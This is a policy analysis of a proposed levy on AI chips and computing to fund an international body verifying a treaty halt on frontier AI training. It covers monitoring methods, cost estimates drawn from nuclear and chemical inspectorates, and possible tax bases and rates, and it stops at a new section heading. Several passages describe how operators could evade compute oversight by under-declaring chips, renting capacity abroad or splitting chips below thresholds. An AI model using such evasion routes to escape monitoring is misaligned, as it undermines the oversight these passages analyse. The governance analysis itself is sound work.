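# Designing a levy on AI computing to fund international AI oversight

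## What the levy must pay for and what has to be decided

A levy on AI computing is a compulsory charge on the chips, rented computing time or electricity that AI uses, with the proceeds reserved for one stated purpose. Here that purpose is international oversight by an organisation whose inspectors and technical staff would check whether states keep an agreement on advanced AI. The levy is still only a proposal. It draws on two mostly separate debates, one about how governments should tax AI and one about how rival governments could verify each other's promises about it.

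The agreement is a halt, under which the states that join it, the parties, stop training more capable general AI systems. Existing systems and narrow ones keep running. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model, while inference is the running of a finished model. A halt is expensive to police because the same chips can do both, so inspectors have to keep checking what a working data centre is doing rather than just confirm that its machines are off.

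### What the oversight body would do

The body needs to know where the chips are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an international registry of AI chips among its options for policymakers. The registry would record the owner and location of each accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations, such as a data-centre GPU).

The oversight body then has to monitor the chips. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on superintelligence provides for continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare their workloads, and the body could rerun some of them at its own facility. For example, if an operator reports that a cluster spent the night answering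 customers' queries, the body could rerun a sample of that work and compare the results and computing time with what the operator reported and the meters recorded. A large gap means the cluster was also doing something else.

Under the draft, if the methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power off the chips, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must verify that they stay off. The body may also limit how fast chips calculate or how fast they exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast links between many chips.

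Computing is easier to monitor than the models themselves. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques do not let an outside party reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier system. Data and algorithms are also hard to control because people can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects. Large-scale AI takes thousands of chips, usually in one building that uses a lot of electricity, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing detectable, countable and possible to withhold. Few firms make the chips, and the Board estimates that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

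Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware could weaken controls on computing, that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. An inspectorate that counts chips will miss a harmful system trained on only a few. This gap matters less at first for a ban on the largest training runs, but more as the computing needed for a given capability falls.

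### The vocabulary of a levy

Most of the terms come from ordinary tax law, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies them to AI. The tax base is what the state measures and charges, such as the megawatt-hours of electricity that data centres use. The rate is the charge on each unit of the base. A specific rate is a fixed sum, such as a few dollars per megawatt-hour. An ad valorem rate is a percentage of a price, such as 3 per cent of the electricity bill. If the price of power halves, the percentage brings in half as much and the fixed sum brings in the same. A percentage also needs a price, and a company that runs its own chips in its own building pays no rent to which a percentage could apply.

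The remitter is the firm that must file the return and pay the levy. Incidence is the economists' term for who ultimately bears the cost, which may not be the remitter. A data-centre operator may pay the levy and then raise its prices, so that an AI developer, and finally the developer's customers, bear most of the cost. Reserved (or "earmarked") revenue is money that the law ties to one use, as the United States ties its fuel taxes to the Highway Trust Fund. Faivre and Cen point out that earmarked money reaches its purpose, but nobody can move it when needs change.

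A charge can aim to raise money or to discourage an activity, and the two aims call for different rates. To discourage, the state sets the rate near the harm that each extra unit does to other people. To raise money, it works backwards from the sum it needs. Revenue R equals the rate t times the base B, and the base itself depends on the rate, because payers react:

R = t × B(t)

The more a levy discourages computing, the less it raises at a given rate. If the body needs $500 million and the base is 100 million units, the rate is $5 a unit. If the levy then reduces the base by half, the body must either charge $10 a unit or go without $250 million.

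Under a halt, the choice is fairly easy. The agreement already forbids the dangerous training runs, and inspectors enforce it, so the levy does not need to make those runs unaffordable. A deterrent price might even make the rule less clear. Faivre and Cen report the objection that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as long as paying it is profitable, and nobody should be able to buy an exemption from a halt. Designers should therefore judge this levy first by whether it raises the money needed. Any fall in the use of computing is a side effect, which they can count as a drawback or a benefit.

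### How much money

Three organisations already do comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, a task known as safeguards. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million from the regular budget to nuclear verification in 2026 and lists a further €40.2 million of work with no regular funding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, has a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring system for nuclear explosions, has a 2026 budget of $139.3 million and more than 300 staff (CTBTO, *The Organization*).

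The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, but most of it pays for work other than verification, such as nuclear safety and administration. Its verification programme and the full budgets of the other two bodies total about $394 million, counting one euro as one dollar. The IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* uses the same rate. A stronger euro would raise the total.

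Published cost estimates for AI oversight are of little help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert views on verification through mechanisms built into the hardware, which range from an optimistic tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". These estimates cover only that technology and don't include the cost of inspectors.

A designer therefore has to estimate the total by adding up its parts, and the IAEA budget is a usable template. Its three inspection divisions take €68.6 million of the regular money, or 40 per cent. Instruments take €25.0 million, secure information technology €18.2 million, analysis of information €14.4 million and laboratories €12.6 million. Most of the rest goes on management, shared services, planning and training. Instruments and information technology make up €16.5 million of the unfunded list and the inspection divisions only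 €1.4 million, so a shortage of money mostly delays equipment. An AI inspectorate would rely on its equipment at least as much as the IAEA does.

The sum below has three cases, in millions of dollars a year.

| Item | Assumption (low / reference / high) | Low | Reference | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 40 / 80 / 200 large sites, 10 inspectors each, $200,000 per inspector | 80 | 160 | 400 |
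| Visits to smaller sites | 1,000 / 2,000 / 4,000 visits at $23,000 | 23 | 46 | 92 |
| Equipment at large sites | $3 million per site, replaced every five years | 24 | 48 | 120 |
| Laboratory for reruns | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 accelerators, all year, at $2 an hour | 18 | 88 | 350 |
| Secure computing and analysis | IAEA level, doubled in the high case | 46 | 46 | 92 |
| Research on methods | Lump sum | 20 | 30 | 100 |
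| Management, planning and training | One fifth on top | 42 | 84 | 231 |
| **Total** | | **253** | **502** | **1,385** |

Some of these inputs are based on existing practice. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes ten inspectors per site if each works about 1,750 hours a year. The price of a visit comes from dividing the cost of the IAEA's inspection divisions by the number of its field activities, which was more than 3,000 in 2024 according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The figure for secure computing and analysis includes the IAEA's unfunded requests, and the one-fifth addition is close to the agency's own proportion. The number of sites, the equipment price, the size of the laboratory, the hourly price of an accelerator, the research sum and the pay of inspectors are assumptions. Other equally reasonable round numbers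 would have moved the middle column by $100 million in either direction.

Rough checks suggest that $500 million is the right order of magnitude. Iran is the most closely inspected state in the IAEA budget, and the lines for it add up to €17.4 million for 2026, including the unfunded part. (The figure of €10.4 million a year in IAEA (2025) leaves out the basic safeguards that Iran would need anyway.) At Iran's level of inspection, $500 million would cover about 29 states. The AI body would cost more per site than the IAEA does. Nuclear Engineering International counts over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, which implies at most €132,000 for each from the IAEA's regular budget. The reference case works out at about $465,000 per site if the 2,000 visits cover 1,000 smaller sites. Much of the difference comes from permanent on-site presence.

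The cost of a visit is the least certain of the borrowed figures. Dividing the OPCW's entire 2026 verification budget by the 210 industry inspections it approved gives €158,000 per inspection. That overstates the cost, because the budget also pays for other verification work, but at that price the reference case would cost more than $800 million.

The reference budget is therefore $500 million a year, a round figure within a wide range and somewhat more than the $394 million combined cost of the IAEA's verification programme and the other two bodies. It is mainly used to compare different levy bases. A $1 billion budget would require doubling every rate, as long as the higher rates did not shrink the base.

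The figure is too low if parties declare several hundred large sites, or if the body has to rerun a sizeable share of workloads instead of a sample. It is also too low for the first year, when equipment for 80 sites costs $240 million upfront instead of $48 million. It is too high if on-chip mechanisms work well enough to replace most resident inspectors, or if national authorities do the routine checks and international staff audit those checks. A smaller industry would also need fewer inspectors, though probably not in proportion, since someone still has to confirm that a data centre's chips are switched off.

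### Tests for a good base

The properties that let inspectors track computing also help tax collectors, up to a point. A good tax base can be measured from records that someone other than the payer can confirm. Electricity meets this standard because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen note that separating the electricity used for AI from the rest is much harder. A base that depends on the payer's own description of the work will produce disputes.

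A levy is also easier to administer when few companies pay it. An administration can audit twenty large companies every year, but with twenty thousand it would have to audit a sample. Chipmaking is attractive to tax because it is concentrated in a handful of firms, although the revenue would then depend on those firms and on the states where they file.

The levy's base should be hard to move. A data centre stays where it was built, but the work inside can go elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid verification, and they could do the same to avoid the levy. How much this matters depends on how many of the states with large data centres are parties.

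The reason to consider a levy is stable revenue, which none of computing's convenient properties provides. The existing inspectorates are funded mainly by assessed contributions, compulsory payments by member states on an agreed scale, and these have proved unreliable. OPCW called on 32 states in arrears to pay. CTBTO (2026) reports a budget frozen in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The IAEA's budget is frozen as well, and the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told the agency's board in May that this meant a further 3.8 per cent reduction in 2027. A month later, in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the EU expressed alarm that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, with more than half of its members yet to pay. Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps, but donors can gain disproportionate influence over the organisation, as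 APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes. A levy would improve on this only if its base stayed stable from year to year, and a halt could shrink some bases sharply.

Lastly, the levy must not undermine inspection. The oversight body depends on honest declarations of chips, sites and workloads, and charging operators for what they declare gives them a reason to declare less. An owner who leaves 1,000 accelerators off the registry to save money also hides them from inspectors, even if he never meant to break the halt. The inspectors then have to separate tax dodgers from treaty violators with the same staff. Where possible, the charge should be based on something a third party already records, such as a chipmaker's shipments or a utility's meter readings. Operators would then save nothing by under-declaring, and inspectors could check the registry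 against the tax records.

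## Published proposals and where their money would go

Under the drafts that set out how to fund an international AI inspectorate, its member states would pay. Under published plans for taxing AI, the revenue would mostly go to other purposes, such as helping displaced workers or funding development projects. The table sorts ten proposals by who would receive the money.

| Proposal | What it charges | Who gets the money |
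|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty draft | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | An international inspection agency |
| US–China-led agreement draft | Members of the governing council, at first only the two countries | An international technical body |
| International public AI laboratory | Licences, leases, services and compliance certificates | The laboratory itself |
| UN fund for AI | Technology transactions, through voluntary donations | Countries with little AI capacity |
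| Token tax | Use of AI models | Countries with and without large stocks of chips |
| Global profits tax | Company profits | National treasuries |
| Tax for AI regulators | AI activity that creates a need for oversight | National regulators |
| Compute tax | Computing power used for AI | Workers, social services or general revenue |
| Sanders bill | Shares in large AI companies, once | A US sovereign wealth fund |
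| Kelly fund | Contributions from technology firms | US workers, infrastructure and environmental projects |

None of the ten proposals reserves the revenue from a compulsory charge on chips, computing or training for an international overseer. A less prominent proposal may do so, since much writing on AI governance appears in working papers and blog posts.

A working levy needs a defined base, a rate, a collector and a rule for passing the money on. The UN idea has a rate but no clear base. The two treaty drafts define units of computing with some care but put no price on them. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, finds that proposals for a new international AI organisation often neglect funding, even though some call for total budgets above $100 billion. A budget of $100 billion is 200 times the annual reference budget of $500 million and would pay for far more than inspection.

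### Drafts that create an overseer

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like present methods, would lead to human extinction. Under the draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would verify compliance, and every party would pay assessed contributions to the agency's regular budget. Contributions would follow a scale based on the one the UN uses for its own dues, with a floor and a ceiling.

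UN dues depend mainly on national income, so a rich country with few data centres would pay more than a poorer country with many. A levy would instead collect the most from countries with the most accelerators. The clause gives no figure for the floor or the ceiling. With a ceiling of 25 per cent, for example, the largest payer would contribute at most $125 million of the reference budget, and the other parties would have to pay the remaining $375 million even if that country had most of the world's accelerators.

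A 15-member Executive Council would set the floor and ceiling and recommend the budget, which a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, would adopt. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them. Large payers may find this hard to accept, because states that contribute little could raise both the budget and the ceiling.

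States could also give money voluntarily, but the clause restricts these gifts to safety research and help for member states, such as shared test facilities. That would keep donors' money away from inspections, where it could buy influence.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, later published a fuller text with a different funding clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would charge only the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The Council would adopt the budget and decide how to divide the costs, both by consensus.

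One of the two countries would therefore pay at least $250 million of the reference budget. Either government could afford that, and two finance ministries can agree more quickly than a hundred. But either could block a budget, and if one stopped paying, the body might lose half its income at once. Late payment is already a problem for the IAEA, even though it has many members to share the risk. Other parties would join for free, which suits a plan to recruit nearly every state, but they would have no vote on the body's budget.

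The technical body that Scher and colleagues describe would probably be smaller than the one in the reference budget, because the US and China would run their own verification in parallel and leave it only the functions that have to be centralized. Some of the cost of resident inspectors would therefore move into the two countries' budgets, where it would be harder to see.

Neither funding clause specifies how a state must raise its contribution, so a party could tax its data centres and pay its dues from the proceeds. This has an advantage over a levy paid directly to the oversight body, because the state would still owe the full amount if the tax raised less than expected.

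Both drafts also contain much of what is needed to define a tax base. They count accelerators in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing power against one Nvidia H100, and they require monitoring of any cluster above 16. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025 and notes that individuals rarely own so many. A yearly fee on monitored clusters would therefore fall on companies and laboratories rather than hobbyists.

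If tax law copied the threshold, however, an emergency decision about safety would also change who owed tax. In both drafts the agency's head may change the cluster size immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. The levy should have its own threshold, which governments can change with the usual notice to taxpayers.

Other plans for an agency would produce records that a tax collector could use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, which could include reports on data-centre usage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that custodians of AI hardware report their computation to both a national and an international agency. A charge on the reported amounts would be simple to calculate but would reward under-reporting.

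*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals of this kind as conceptual or in early negotiation. They depend on techniques that are not yet good enough for governance, including meters on the chips. A levy on metered computation could not begin until those meters are good enough.

The international public AI laboratory would mainly develop AI. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a joint venture of states and citizens with an initial endowment of more than $15 billion, most of it from project finance. Its later income would come from licences, leased infrastructure, services and compliance certificates. An inspectorate could also charge for certificates, since each firm would then pay for the checks it made necessary. But a certifier funded by fees has a reason to issue more certificates, and the rest of the laboratory's income depends on selling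 AI, which would be a conflict of interest for any body enforcing a halt.

A levy on computing has a milder form of this conflict. At a constant rate, the oversight body's income would rise whenever the industry grew, so its managers would gain from the growth they are supposed to watch. Fixing the budget first, then setting each year's rate by dividing that budget by the amount of computing taxed, would remove the incentive because the rate would fall as computing expanded.

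### International funds with other purposes

UN (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres to the General Assembly, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity to acquire basic skills, computing, data and models. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, a range that includes the reference budget. Under the proposal, the fund could close once it has met its goals, whereas an inspectorate has to last as long as the agreement.

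Governments and philanthropies would supply the core funding. Guterres suggests several additional sources, including a consortium of large technology platforms whose members would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $500 million a year at those rates would require $1 trillion to $5 trillion of eligible transactions. The proposal does not specify which transactions count. The base would be much larger if it included online advertising and card payments as well as cloud bills.

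Guterres calls the contribution a donation rather than a tax, but the two precedents he draws on are largely compulsory. Universal service funds collect money from telecommunications companies to extend networks to underserved areas, and a charge on airline tickets supports Unitaid, an international health agency. The ticket charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. A voluntary charge on a similar base would probably raise less, because platforms that donated would bear a cost that their competitors could avoid.

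The fund's governance would also work badly for an inspectorate. Donors would sit on the steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the countries that receive help. If technology companies paid for inspections on those terms, they would help direct their own inspectors. A compulsory levy avoids this, because paying a tax does not normally entitle a company to a seat on the committee.

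A more useful idea in the UN report is to issue bonds against future contributions. The model comes from Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. Donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi receives the money immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

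An AI oversight body would have a similar need in its first year, when it must equip all its large sites at once. Borrowing against the levy could cover the extra cost. But investors would worry that a halt might shrink the levy's base, so states would probably have to guarantee repayment, as Gavi's donors in effect do with their binding pledges.

In February 2026 Guterres repeated his appeal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with a target of $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which implies a company with revenue of more than $300 billion. The comparison makes the sum look affordable, but the appeal does not oblige any company to pay it.

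Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who helped negotiate the 2015 Paris Agreement, has suggested levies on AI to fund climate finance. If levies for climate finance and AI oversight were charged on the same base, companies would pay both levies, and supporters of each cause would have a reason to resist an increase for the other. An agreement on oversight would need binding terms that reserve its share of the revenue before any is committed to other uses.

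The choice of collector also affects who benefits. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It contrasts a "Compute North", the few wealthy countries that host most advanced chips, with a "Compute South" that has to rent them. Northern governments have legal authority over the chips and can tax them, so the South benefits only if the tax provides for sharing the revenue. An oversight body would likewise depend on the few governments that collect most of a levy on computing. Having few collectors makes the levy easier to administer, but it also means that a single government could withhold a large part of the budget.

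Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a tax on company profits, with higher rates for the most profitable firms. The tax is meant to protect countries' revenue if AI moves income from workers to companies and concentrates profits in a few of them. Countries could introduce it by raising the minimum rates in an existing plan of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules. The tax would not pay for inspectors, but a levy on AI computing could also set a common minimum rate, so that governments could not attract data centres by undercutting their neighbours.

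### A national tax for regulators

The domestic proposal closest to an oversight levy comes from Faivre and Cen, who give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for regulatory capacity. On the third, they argue that a company can finance its own compliance, but no single company will fully fund the public agencies, incident databases and testing tools that the whole industry needs. Annual budgets can fill the gap only while politicians consider the work a priority.

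The US sums they cite are small. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST requested $73 million for 2027, and the reference budget is almost seven times that. NIST's money pays for research and standards in one country, so it is a poor guide to what international inspection costs. But it does suggest how politically difficult the funding would be. If the US and China split the budget equally, Congress would send $250 million a year to a foreign body, more than three times NIST's request for its work at home.

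Faivre and Cen offer tobacco as a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration funds tobacco regulation with user fees from the companies it regulates. A user fee is legally different from a general tax, but the tobacco fees show that an industry can pay for its own supervision. The precedent is weaker for an international levy, because the tobacco fees support an agency of the same government that imposes them. An international levy would need a national law that reserves the revenue and a second commitment to transfer it to the international body every year.

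For a tax that funds regulators, Faivre and Cen suggest a base that follows the activity creating the need for oversight, such as the computing used in frontier training, and a rate just high enough to meet the goal. This makes sense under ordinary regulation, because more frontier training means more work for regulators and more revenue to pay for it. A halt would reduce permitted frontier training, and the revenue from taxing it, to almost nothing, while inspectors would have more work because they would have to confirm that the training had stopped. The "steady source of revenue" that Faivre and Cen expect from a tax on the AI sector would then have to come from inference, existing chips or electricity.

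They also identify a procedural advantage in the US, where Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority under budget reconciliation. Other bills often need a larger majority to overcome obstruction in the Senate, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the levy could be easier to enact than the agreement it funds. It would also be easier to repeal, and a later Congress could cut off the money without formally leaving the agreement.

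### Taxes for workers and citizens

The best-known US proposals have domestic purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. A one-time tax can support a permanent oversight body if the body spends only the fund's returns. With a return of 4 per cent a year, the fund would need $12.5 billion to cover the reference budget. A fund that held mostly AI shares would be a bad choice, because a halt would probably reduce their value just as the inspectors started work. Its managers would have to sell the shares beforehand and invest in something else.

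Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would spend contributions from technology firms on workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Kelly has not said whether the contribution would be a tax or how much companies would pay. Both points matter to an inspectorate, which cannot hire permanent staff if firms may be free to refuse to contribute.

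Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* links versions of a "compute tax" to Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Advocates disagree on whether the tax should redistribute wealth, slow automation or fund social services. These aims conflict, because a tax that slowed automation would raise less money for social services.

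Some proposals to spend the revenue domestically include AI safety. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* lists safety research, grid upgrades, worker training and open-source models among the things an AI tax could fund. Unless the law reserved money for them, research and inspection would compete every year with spending that voters notice more.

The US government may also want to keep the tax base at home. In November 2026, President Donald Trump said US technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He gave no details. If he imposed the tax, a US company with a data centre abroad could owe one charge to the US government for the data centre's location and another to the oversight body for its computing. Negotiators would have to decide whether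 the company could deduct one charge from the other and, if so, which recipient would lose the money.

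## Charging the sale of advanced chips

A state can first charge for AI computing when a new accelerator is delivered. Few firms design these chips, so a tax office could audit every payer. But lawmakers first have to define which chips count, when the charge is due, who pays it and what record proves the amount.

### Which chips count

A list of named chip models would go out of date within months. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the next quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). A definition based on performance would have covered the Rubin chips from the first delivery.

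US export controls already use such a definition. They rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as operations multiplied by bit width. The first number is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and the second is the length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

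TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length (989 × 16) gives almost the same rating as at 8 bits. A chip designer therefore usually can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed at another precision. The definition should specify "dense" operations, because Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip numbers that are zero.

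The US controls introduced in 2023 cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30 per cent of an H100. A levy could use the same threshold, but it would need an exemption for consumer products, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300. Any threshold also gives designers a reason to split one large chip into several small ones. The US rules address this with a second test, which divides performance by the area of silicon.

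The same measurement can set the amount due. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the charge on it would be about 2.3 times the charge on an H100.

Peak speed is a poor measure of how much work some buyers can get from their chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of chips to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the agent capacity by mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of peak computing. A levy on peak speed would therefore undercharge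 Blackwell owners relative to the work their chips can do.

Peak speed is still a better unit for a tax than Epoch's index of agent capacity. The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed and a laboratory can test it, whereas the index is a model's prediction. In a test with one AI system, a Blackwell chip delivered about half of what the index predicted, and taxpayers could dispute such a gap for years.

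### When the charge falls due and who pays

A chip passes through several hands before it does any work, and a state could collect at any of these points.

| Moment | Who pays | Proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factory | Foundry | Production and shipping records | The chip may not be finished |
| First sale | Chip designer | Invoice and serial numbers | Some designers keep their chips |
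| Import | Importer | Customs declaration | Misses chips made and used in one country |
| Installation | Data-centre owner | Chip registry | Relies on the owner's declaration |

The foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, looks like the simplest company to remit the levy. TSMC makes most advanced chips, and *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) shows how much of its business now comes from AI. But some of TSMC's silicon goes to other firms for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so TSMC's records would not always show a finished accelerator. US sanctions also bar TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, so China would need a separate company to remit the levy. Most of the money would also pass through Taiwan, whose legal position in a treaty is awkward.

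The foundry's price is also a much smaller base for the levy. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so the direct costs of its products were about 25 cents per dollar of sales. TSMC receives only part of that. A percentage levy on TSMC's price would therefore have to be at least four times as high as one on Nvidia's to raise the same sum.

There are nearly as few chip designers. Epoch AI covers five (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which it says together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies know how fast each chip is, they issue the invoices, and auditors already examine their accounts. Four of the five are American, so the US Treasury would collect most of the money, and the oversight body would depend on Washington to pass it on.

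Inspectors couldn't check the returns using public figures alone. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many units they sell, and most of Epoch's estimates have a 90 per cent range whose upper end is about twice its lower end. The tax office would need the designers' own shipping records.

Server makers such as Dell and Foxconn, which build the chips into machines, often know where a machine is going when the chip designer doesn't. But there are more server makers than chip designers, and the price of a server also covers ordinary processors, memory, cooling and other parts the levy isn't meant to tax. Their delivery records would be more useful for checking the designers' returns.

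The chip's designer is therefore the best party to pay the levy. It would pay once per chip, when it delivers the finished accelerator to a customer or to its own data centre. It would also enter the chip's serial number in the international registry at that point, so that later buyers could check that the levy had been paid. Importers would pay the levy on chips from designers in countries outside the agreement, because those countries' governments would have no duty to collect it.

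Charging at installation instead of on delivery would also delay the oversight body's revenue by about three months, the lag Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its first use.

### Chips that nobody sells

Google designs its TPUs and has kept most of them for its own data centres. A levy set as a percentage of the sale price is hard to apply to these chips because Google doesn't sell them. Epoch AI faces the same problem when it estimates spending on chips. For Nvidia it uses the price customers pay, and for TPUs the estimated price Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Now that outside customers such as Anthropic are buying TPUs, Epoch plans to use an average price across all buyers. A tax office that used such an average would have to defend it in court.

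Basing the charge on the supplier's price would favour companies that make chips for themselves. Suppose two equally powerful chips each cost $10,000 to produce. One designer sells its chip for $40,000, a margin close to Nvidia's, and the other keeps its chip for its own use. A charge of 0.12 per cent comes to $48 on the first and $12 on the second.

A saving of $36 would not lead a company to design its own chip. The larger problem is that revenue would shrink as captive chips spread, even if total computing grew. The companies most likely to switch are also Nvidia's largest customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, and several are developing their own accelerators.

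A fixed sum per H100-equivalent avoids this, because the levy would be the same on both chips in the example. It also protects the oversight body's income from changes in Nvidia's pricing. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter and plans to revise its prices afterwards. It has also signed $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies that give it a share of their rental income on top of the hardware price. A levy set as a percentage of the sale price would not apply to that share.

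A fixed sum has the disadvantage of rising relative to the price of chips as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an H100-equivalent halves, the same $27 takes twice as large a share of it. Resetting the rate each year to fit the budget would offset this as long as sales keep growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the charge could fall by 60 per cent each year and still raise $500 million.

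### What the charge would raise

The simplest calculation uses Nvidia's accounts. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $107.6 billion, or about $430 billion a year at the same pace. The rate that raises the reference budget is:

$500 million ÷ $430 billion ≈ 0.12 per cent

The required rate would have been 0.14 per cent one quarter earlier, when the revenue was $89 billion. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its next financial year, so the rate would keep falling unless a halt stopped the sales.

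Nvidia's data-centre revenue is an imperfect base for the levy. It includes networking equipment, which Nvidia's accounts combine with computing in one segment. If a third of the revenue came from products other than accelerators, the rate would have to rise to 0.17 per cent. But the figure also leaves out every other maker, and including them would lower the rate. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which attributes over 60 per cent of the world's accelerator capacity to Nvidia.

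A fixed sum requires an estimate of how much computing power all the makers deliver. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running. The AI Index gives 17.1 million for early 2026. Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*, citing Bloomberg Economics, reports a newer Epoch estimate of 18.3 million for Nvidia alone in the second quarter of 2026.

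These figures allow two rough estimates of the world total for mid-2026. If Nvidia's 18.3 million was still about 60 per cent of the capacity, the total would be about 30 million. If the total grew from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.6-fold, it would be 32 million after six months. The calculations below use 30 million.

With 2.6-fold growth, the total a year earlier would have been about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, so the makers delivered about 18.5 million during the year. Dividing $500 million by that number gives a charge of about $27 per H100-equivalent.

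| Charge | Base | Needed for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of Nvidia's data-centre sales | $430 billion a year | 0.12% |
| Fixed sum on new chips, all makers | 18.5 million H100-equivalents a year | $27 each |
| Yearly fee, stock at end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | $25 each |
| Yearly fee, stock in mid-2026 | 30 million H100-equivalents | $17 each |

The one-time charge would be $62 for a TPU v7 and $27 for an H100. The H100 charge is less than 0.1 per cent of the chip's 2025 price of roughly $31,000. An error of a third in the estimated stock would change the charge by several dollars, which would matter to the oversight body's budget but hardly to a buyer.

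### A yearly fee on installed chips

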